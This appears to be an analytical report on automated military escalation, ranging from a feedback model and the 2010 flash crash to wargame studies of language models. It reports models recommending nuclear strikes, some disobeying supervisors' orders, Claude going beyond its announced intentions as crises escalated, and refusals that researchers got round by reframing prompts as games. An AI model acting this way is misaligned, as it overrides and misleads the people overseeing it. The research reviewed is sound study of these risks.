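Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that n actors respond to one another in rounds. Each actor's next action equals r times the sum of the others' last actions. Every action provokes responses from n − 1 actors, so the total amount of action is multiplied by (n − 1)r each round. If r is 0.4, each actor responds to another's action with one 40% as strong.

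| Actors | Factor per round | What follows one initial act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | It dies out, and all the acts add up to 1.7 times the first |
| 3 | 0.8 | It dies out, but all the acts add up to 5 times the first |
| 4 | 1.2 | Each round is larger, reaching ten times the start in about 13 rounds |
| 5 | 1.6 | It reaches ten times the start in 5 rounds |
| 6 | 2.0 | It passes ten times the start in 4 rounds |

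Adding a fourth actor can make a fading quarrel grow, even if each actor responds as mildly as before. With n actors, the quarrel grows whenever the response strength r is above 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two actors, 0.5 for three and 0.2 for six.

With four actors, 13 rounds take 13 seconds if each round lasts a second, and 13 days if each lasts a day. The latter is slightly longer than the time between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's declaration of war. In this model, speed doesn't affect whether the exchange grows, but it determines how long people have to intervene and lower r. Even with days to intervene, they may fail, as they did in 1914.

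In the model, if one of four actors switches off its automatic responses, the other three are left with a factor of 0.8 and the exchange dies out. With six actors, three would have to switch theirs off. But if officers in a state without automatic responses study the damage for an hour and then respond to all of it at once, they restart the exchange at a higher level. In that case, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is right that human control only delays the escalation.

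The result depends most on the assumption that r stays the same as the number of actors grows. A navy with 20 missiles has only 20 to fire, whether it faces one opponent or five. If each actor responds to the average of the others' actions, which is the same as dividing r by n − 1, the number of actors makes no difference. Real forces probably lie in between. Missiles run out, so r should fall quickly as actors are added to a battle at sea. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so r may fall much less in cyberspace.

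The model also assumes that every actor responds to every other. If the four actors are two pairs of allies, each has only two opponents, the factor is 0.8 and the exchange dies out. But even between two actors, one side's restraint doesn't guarantee that the exchange will die out. If one returns 0.4 of what it receives and the other returns three times what it receives, the exchange grows by a factor of 1.2 every two rounds. And r can rise during a crisis, when commanders often loosen their rules for opening fire.

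### The market crash of 6 May 2010

The only public evidence of how opposing military programs interact comes from wargames with automated forces. The best-documented runaway exchange between machines took place on American financial markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

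Traders were already nervous that day about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Mini contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and selling them protected the company against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

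Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very fast and hold little for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In that time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which raised volume further. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains this loop. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

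The program's target was only 9 per cent, but if every contract it sold had led other traders to exchange more than about ten, total volume would have risen each minute, and the program's own sales with it. As in the model, a weak response to many others can be enough to cause escalation.

By 2:45 there were few buyers left apart from the fast traders. In 14 seconds they passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, almost half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

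At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard stops trading when waiting orders would push the price beyond a preset range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopens with an auction. In those five seconds selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Once trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices climbed, so the pause had broken the loop without anyone switching off the program that helped start it.

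CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting traders place the orders that turned the market. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also concluded that such a pause can work. Few people can have understood what was happening within five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving programs time to reset and orders time to build up.

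A single pause for all traders had calmed the E-Mini market, but the share market then lost most of its buyers when many firms paused separately. These firms had built automatic pauses into their systems, and falling prices set off many of them at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether their data were wrong or whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. With few real buyers or sellers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Prices were mostly back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the market closed.

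Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved the same way when prices fell during the crash as they had on the three previous days. Testing their programs on an ordinary day would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. Trials against a simulated opponent could similarly miss problems in military software that appear when it meets a real one.

The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced a five-minute halt in trading of any large company's shares when the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* had called for such "deep breath mechanisms" because computers now trade faster than people can follow.

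### Why armed forces cannot copy the trading pause

All E-Mini trades pass through one exchange's computers, so a single safeguard can stop everyone at once. Hostile armed forces have no shared exchange. Each would have to halt its own systems and trust that the others had done the same, and whoever stopped first would be exposed if the others had not. The firms trading on 6 May had also accepted the exchange's rules, including its definition of an excessive price movement, as a condition of trading there. Two navies have no such agreement on how many warning shots are too many. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades that evening, but the damage from a missile strike can't be reversed.

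Markets also have a stabilizing mechanism that armed conflict lacks. A falling price attracts bargain-hunters whose buying stops the fall, whereas a weakened opponent may attract further attacks.

Events in a military crisis are also harder to reconstruct than those in a market crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. They had time-stamped records of every E-Mini trade and could interview the firms. Leaders in a military crisis would have a few hours and only their own side's logs.

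These differences make the military case worse but not more likely. The crash is good evidence that programs that each follow their instructions can together produce a result nobody wanted, and that a brief halt can end it. But it is no basis for estimating how often armed forces will connect their weapons in a way that allows such a loop.

### Cyber defence, uncrewed craft and air defence

An escalation loop between armed forces can form only if at least two sides respond automatically and each response does something that the other side's system detects as an attack. Cyber defence fits these conditions best, because nothing has to physically travel and a round can take less than a second. Most automatic cyber defences only block intruders, which changes nothing on the intruder's own network, so the danger comes from programs that strike back.

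In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind, which he said could detect a foreign cyberattack and retaliate with no person involved. The American government has not confirmed his description. Snowden worried that an attacker could route an attack through another country, causing the agency to retaliate against the wrong one. This problem is serious when several rivals are active at once, because one intruder could cause two other states' systems to attack each other.

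Governments have been slow to respond to large cyberattacks. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, software that spread by itself from Ukrainian companies to others around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, almost eight months later. An automatic system would have had to settle attribution (working out who carried out an act and whether somebody ordered it) in seconds.

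Uncrewed craft can meet at close range in the air or at sea, and some already choose targets without an operator. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that were beyond their operators' control. Their software had learned to look for fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. According to *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026), the onboard AI reportedly picked the object to attack, and the drone had no components for remote piloting.

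Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so this attack could not start one. But in a crisis short of war, a government that agreed to a pause could not call back a drone like this. George's principle that the head of government must control each military step would then apply only until launch.

Drones also give leaders a reason to hold back, because nobody dies when one is lost. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, warns that governments may send drones where they would never send a crew, because less is at risk, and that an opponent may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate act. If both sides' drones could return fire on their own,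 several such errors might occur before a leader heard of the first.

Air defence has the longest record of automation and some of the clearest failures. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot unit shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. The Patriot crews were allowed to reject the system's advice but had very little time to question it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this is typical, and that short decision times and automation bias turn supervision into "rubber-stamping".

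An interceptor that destroys a missile ends an exchange because it does not harm the state that fired the missile. The risk of an escalating loop begins when the system hits a crewed aircraft, or when software traces the missile's path and fires at the launcher. A mistake may also involve a country outside the conflict. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders and had about ten seconds to decide, which left him almost no time for judgement.

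International talks on autonomous weapons deal mainly with the laws of war and pay noticeably less attention to nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. Agreed limits on autonomy could cover both, but a weapon that always obeys the laws of war could still take part in a loop of automated escalation.

### Is a war at machine speed realistic?

No known war has begun through an exchange between machines. Every government that went to war in 1914 decided to do so, and the same is true of most wars since. This is limited evidence about the risk, because few armed forces have yet let software attack another state's forces in peacetime. It is still some evidence, since armed forces have had automatic air defences for decades and no error by these systems is known to have caused a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), introducing a collection of articles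 on AI and the decision to go to war, count automated systems among the ways existing technology could enter that decision.

Physical distance is a stronger reason for doubt. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, a fleet may need days to arrive, and armies need weeks to assemble. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 20 kilometres. At six minutes a round, the 13 rounds in the model would take 78 minutes. An officer could call a halt in that time, but six governments might not agree on one. An exchange can be over in seconds if the weapons are already within close range or if nothing has to move.

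The usual reply is that a very short exchange could cause a slower and larger one. Suppose two cyber-defence programs damage each other's networks for half a minute, and one of those networks also serves a nuclear early-warning system. The side that loses part of its early warning may think the other is preparing a first strike. People would still make every later decision, but in a situation that the programs had created and that neither side could quickly explain.

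Leaders can also wait, as Kennedy did in October 1962 after a Soviet missile killed Major Anderson. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve hundreds and did not report the alert as a confirmed strike. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes him saying 30 years later that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night." The same article quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, on AI tools that cut hours or days of work to seconds. Cooper insists that humans will always decide what to shoot and when.

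Waiting is easier for leaders who believe that their forces would survive an attack. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, can now track mobile targets that once relied on movement and hiding, including many missiles and submarines. If he is right, fewer leaders will feel safe enough to wait. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI can speed up escalation while overwhelming decision-makers with information, so they may make poor use of the minutes they have.

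A whole war fought at machine speed seems unlikely, mainly because of the distance between opposing forces. A short burst of automated exchanges is much more plausible, especially in networks and between craft that already operate close together. Leaders would then face damage, deaths and contradictory logs, and the outcome would depend on whether they assumed the other side had acted deliberately.

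### Automating a threat on purpose

A government might also give up control deliberately, rather than as a side effect of wanting speed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a state could automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an American theorist of nuclear strategy, compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer that launches when it detects a forbidden act would similarly prevent a government from backing down.

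The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee retaliation after an attack. Such a system can calm a crisis, because a leader who knows that their own side will retaliate even if struck first has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with two former American arms-control officials, includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned instead with an offensive use, in which a state seizes territory and relies on an automated system to keep others from intervening.

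Three survey experiments, described in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and published in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*, tested the idea. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, then explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if it does. In one version Putin would decide on the launch himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

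In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely when the launch would be automatic than when Putin would decide. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. One in five strongly opposed crossing the line Putin had set when the launch would be automatic, compared with about one in nine when the decision was his.

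The 117 members of parliament in the third experiment did not find the threat more believable when it was automated. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a person or a machine was in charge. Yet they were about 9 points less willing to cross the line when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have found it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. Their August article reports that automated threats were more credible, which holds for the public but not for the people closest to the decision. No real leader has yet faced such a threat, and survey answers are a weak guide to how one would behave.

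Schelling's game has only two drivers, while this scenario involves many countries. The machine launches if any NATO member uses missiles or aircraft, so Britain's restraint protects Britain only if every ally also holds back. If the machine is certain to respond, and there is a 60 per cent chance that another ally will strike whatever Britain does, British restraint lowers the risk of a launch only from 100 per cent to 60. Britain therefore has a much weaker reason to give in than a single opponent would. Even if each of NATO's 32 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of holding back, there would be only about a 72 per cent chance that all of them did.

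The effect reverses if the allies need one another's consent. NATO acts by consensus, so frightening one member may be enough to stop a NATO operation. An automated threat might stop NATO from acting as a whole but fail to deter Poland and the Baltic states from acting on their own. The experiments cannot settle this, because Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed only British respondents and asked only about British participation alongside other NATO forces.

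More opponents also mean more ways to trigger an automatic launch system by mistake. Russia's system would have to tell a NATO missile from a Ukrainian one, and a third party that wanted a war between Russia and NATO could start one by deceiving the system's sensors. Other nuclear states might also copy the idea. Committing to automatic launch gives a state an advantage only if its opponent can still back down. If several states had such systems, one launch could trigger the next, much as one mobilisation led to another in 1914. In the model, each state would have raised its own r and given up the ability to lower it.

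An override switch would reduce this danger but weaken the threat, because an opponent who knew about the switch could expect Putin to use it. There is a hint of this in the second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might well allow an override. People still found the automated threat more believable than the human one, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

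## What have wargames and simulations with AI found?

Unlike the people who answered Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, players in a wargame face the consequences of their choices on the next turn. They take the roles of governments or commanders and choose actions under a set of rules. Researchers have used wargames to study automation in crises, first with people commanding automated forces and then with language models as the players. A two-player game leaves out the allies, mediators and bystanders who can change how a crisis ends.

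### From human players to language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in a near future where many weapons can act on their own. Human players took part in a confrontation in East Asia that involved the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Some switched their forces to autonomous mode to show resolve by giving up control, and the speed of those forces then caused escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. This was a single game, and its designers had to assume how weapons that did not yet exist would behave, so it illustrates how escalation could happen but does not estimate how often it would.

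In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations using only language models. Each nation had its own history and goals, and one model played all eight in any given run. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear strikes. Another model then worked out the consequences and described them to all eight. Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

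*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a later paper that reused the design, reports that all five models escalated early and none calmed the conflict over the two weeks. The models tended towards arms races, and their sudden jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the last stage of training, in which people reward the answers they prefer. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rare events weighed heavily in the average score because a nuclear strike scored 60 and a peace negotiation −2, so one strike cancelled out 30 negotiations.

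Newer models have behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 of them, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to study legal and moral harm, using scenarios that more closely resemble possible future wars.

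Unlike most of this research, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compares language models with experts. In the study, 214 national-security specialists played in teams on the American side of a fictional crisis with China, and language models then simulated the same teams. China's moves were scripted, and nuclear weapons were not an option. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario.

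When a model wrote out a discussion among its simulated players before they chose, the players, unlike real teams, kept up what Lamparth and colleagues called a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. Kennedy's advisers moved from an air strike to a blockade partly because they disagreed for days, and simulated advisers who always agree cannot help a leader in that way.

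### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports 21 games between two rival nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

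Payne reports that nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield (tactical nuclear use) in 95 per cent of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two an accident turned a smaller nuclear step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

The 95 per cent figure depends on how Payne counted. He gave each action a number that the players did not see, and any action at or above 450, the number for limited nuclear use, counted as crossing the nuclear threshold. But the scale puts a threat of strategic nuclear attack at 850 and a final warning at 950. A player that only made threats would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons, although Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a player fired a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95 per cent.

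The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. A game could also end through surrender, mutual destruction or a turn limit, but not through a negotiated settlement like the secret bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Payne found it alarming that no model picked any of the eight concessions on the list in about 650 choices. But this is weak evidence of how the same models would act where a concession could end the danger.

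The rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 in a game that ended on turn 7. Claude also managed its reputation. At low levels of conflict it did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. An opponent that had learned to trust its early signals would have been misled as the conflict escalated.

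Deadlines had the largest effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the 450 line and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the line every time and won six games out of eight. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a crisis by definition leaves leaders little time, and an ultimatum such as Austria-Hungary's in 1914 imposes this kind of pressure. A model that seems cautious in ordinary testing may behave differently when told that time is running out.

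### One decision, asked many times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions on a much larger scale. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each scenario involves one or two unnamed states, and the researchers put different real countries into these roles. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

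The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent of answers (the Chinese model ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM, also Chinese). Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent, and Claude never did. These figures are far lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because they count single answers, whereas his counts games. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, with about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of such games would include it. With six states making decisions over the same 16 turns, the figure would be 85 per cent. Payne's rules and his way of counting threats presumably account for much of the remaining difference.

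The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Changing which country the models advised had a bigger effect than changing the wording. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

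Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory for Alpha. Touchent also varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each combination 30 times.

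When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning, but it launched in every French run, compared with 53 per cent of the English ones. Five other models launched in nearly every condition. Claude had translated the prompts, which could have introduced small differences, so Touchent also gave Claude Sonnet the same English prompt and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

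This experiment also produced an unplanned result. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English, the language of the prompt, raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Officers who make a harmless-looking change to a prompt during a crisis may therefore alter the advice without noticing. Allies who consult one model in their own languages might also receive different advice about the same event, though Touchent did not test Russian or Chinese.

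GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its behaviour varied widely between them. It was the most restrained player in Payne's tournament when there was no deadline, and it almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. But in Touchent's scenario it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when Alpha was far ahead. A government that chose a model based on only one such test could get the opposite of the behaviour it wanted.

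### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think that people who want to keep language models out of national-security work have given up on them too early. They reran Rivera and colleagues' game from the neutral start, with eight nations and ten runs for each setting. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard test because they reasoned that a better-trained model should be easier to restrain.

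Lowering the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking each nation to write private thoughts about how to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction cut the score by 28 per cent, and a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

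These are large effects for changes that any user could make, but Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and a government that always gave way would score very well. A useful adviser has to protect a country's interests as well as avoid war. The instructions also went to all eight nations at once, which in the (n − 1)r model amounts to lowering everyone's response strength together. A real government controls only its own prompts, and its rivals might take advantage of its restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's games. Elbaum and Panter also did not test the instructions after an invasion or under a deadline, when a government would need them most.

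Low temperature makes a model's answers more alike, so a staff that asked the same question five times might mistake the agreement for confidence. Whether the repeated answer was good would depend on the model.

### Games with three or more sides

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether a third side makes war more likely. In each round, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and one attack ended the game. Agents did best by attacking while the others did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another agent attacked. Peace for everyone ranked above war for everyone. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played 320 games in total.

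War broke out in 65 per cent of the games with two agents and 81 per cent of those with three. Some increase would be expected even if each agent behaved the same way in both, because a third agent adds another chance that somebody attacks. GPT-5 Mini went to war in 75 per cent of its two-agent games, the rate expected if each agent independently attacked half the time. Three such agents would go to war in 87.5 per cent of games, and the actual figure was 95. The same calculation for all four models accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point increase. Most of the rest came from Claude Sonnet, which had no wars in its 20 two-agent games but had wars in 6 of its 20 three-agent games. Those six games are the study's best evidence that an extra rival changes how an agent behaves, but they are a small sample.

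Letting two agents exchange public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5 per cent. Some agents used the messages to propose a rule that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round in advance. Chupilkin did not test messages among three agents, where a third agent would also see each promise. When he told two agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, usually in the first round. The agents reasoned that if everyone would attack in the last round, there was no point in waiting for it. This fits Payne's finding about deadlines, although real leaders still have to deal with one another after an ultimatum expires.

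In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) built a six-sided game around President Trump's pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds. They counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave the alliance as escalation. These made up 10.7 per cent of choices at baseline and 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. With a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the rate was 10.9 per cent.

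Adl and Williams also expected that casting Russia as a spoiler would make everybody more aggressive, but escalation was lower with the spoiler (16.1 per cent) than without it (22.2 per cent). A visible troublemaker may have given the others a reason to cooperate. But the evidence is weak. By Adl and Williams' own classification, 1,160 of their 3,615 game files came from a mock program that stood in for the models, and 317 of those are among the English games behind their main results. The evidence for their claim that some models found a peaceful way for Washington to gain concessions is weaker still. Of the 58 games in which this happened, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the files in those languages passed their test for real model output.

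*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human players in four exercises written for university students. Three concerned international tensions over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, with five or six actors each. The fourth concerned an American wildfire, with companies and relief agencies in the main roles. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. The students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, but each model was told to pick both rounds for every actor in one answer. The models therefore had no rival's move to respond to, which may explain some of the decline.

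The number of sides therefore says little unless the sides also react to one another.

| Study | Sides | Do they react to one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Several | Yes, with human players |
| Rivera and colleagues | 8 | Yes, but one model plays all of them |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 2 | No, a script supplies China's moves |
| Payne | 2 | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | 1 or 2 | No, there is one decision |
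| Touchent | 2 | No, there is one decision |
| Elbaum and Panter | 8 | Yes, but one model plays all of them |
| Chupilkin | 2 or 3 | Yes, until somebody attacks |
| Adl and Williams | 6 | Yes, but many runs were mock ones |
| Solopova and colleagues | 5 or 6 | No, one model chooses for everybody |

### Is a simulated crisis good evidence?

A language model may act differently when the prompt presents a crisis as a game. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. His launch rates come from this version, which the models were more willing to answer. The rates may still be relevant to military use, since staff asking a model for options would probably describe the request as a planning exercise.

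Human players also know that nobody will die, and their games have given conflicting results. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified American games from the Cold War and found that officials and experts were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. In Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 game in which American officials tried out real war plans, the fighting escalated to a catastrophic nuclear exchange. A game's design affects its results whether the players are humans or language models. Researchers can compare human games with what leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis and other real crises, but no comparable record exists for language models.

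The list of options can also affect the result. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Such offers can end crises, but the original list did not include them. Jensen and colleagues reply that fixed options let them change one thing at a time, and that real planners also give leaders a short list. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that whoever writes the list, in a study or a ministry, partly determines the decision.

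The wording of the prompts raises a similar problem. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and some of Payne's scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that models given identical descriptions behaved very differently, so the Cold War setting cannot have dictated the results. He is right that the models differed, but his answer does not address how far the wording and the rules pushed all of them in the same direction.

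Fictional leaders also have no voters or dead soldiers to answer for, and Touchent's prompt never mentioned civilians. In the English runs where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet sometimes raised moral objections unprompted. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it did so and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. A prompt that described the victims might therefore have produced fewer launches, although the model may have mentioned morality only when it was already going to hold back. Domestic politics can also push leaders away from restraint, as the abuse of the Indian diplomat who announced the truce of May 2025 suggests. Leaving it out makes the games less realistic, but does not consistently make them too warlike or too peaceful.

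Finally, companies replace their models within months, and newer ones have already succeeded all three that Payne used. Some patterns persist across generations of models. Payne saw similarities with earlier models' behaviour in simpler games, and the 12 models tested in 2025 escalated much as the five in Rivera and colleagues' study had. But specific rates may not hold for newer models. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, far less time than researchers usually need to design, run and publish a study. The scenarios and prompts remain useful after the results are out of date, and a government can rerun them on any model it is about to adopt.

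### What a government can learn about its own adviser

A government that uses language models as advisers can use these studies as a list of faults to check for. It should ask the same question many times, in each language its officials use, with the roles reversed, and with and without a deadline. It should test the system as its staff will use it, because Jensen and colleagues warn that added instructions, documents and tools may change a model's behaviour. It should also check whether the model ever suggests a concession or a conditional offer unprompted.

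The more governments consult the same model, the more likely it is that at least one of them receives extreme advice. Suppose six nuclear-armed states each ask the model once about the same crisis, and it recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. The chance that at least one state receives that advice is 74 per cent. Officials in a state that received it would not know whether the others had received milder advice.

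Staff should give more weight to the action an AI recommends than to its reasons, because an official who reads only the reasons could miss how severe the action is. All six models in Solopova and colleagues' study mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, but the actions they chose became more severe from the first round to the second. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 recommended several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited".

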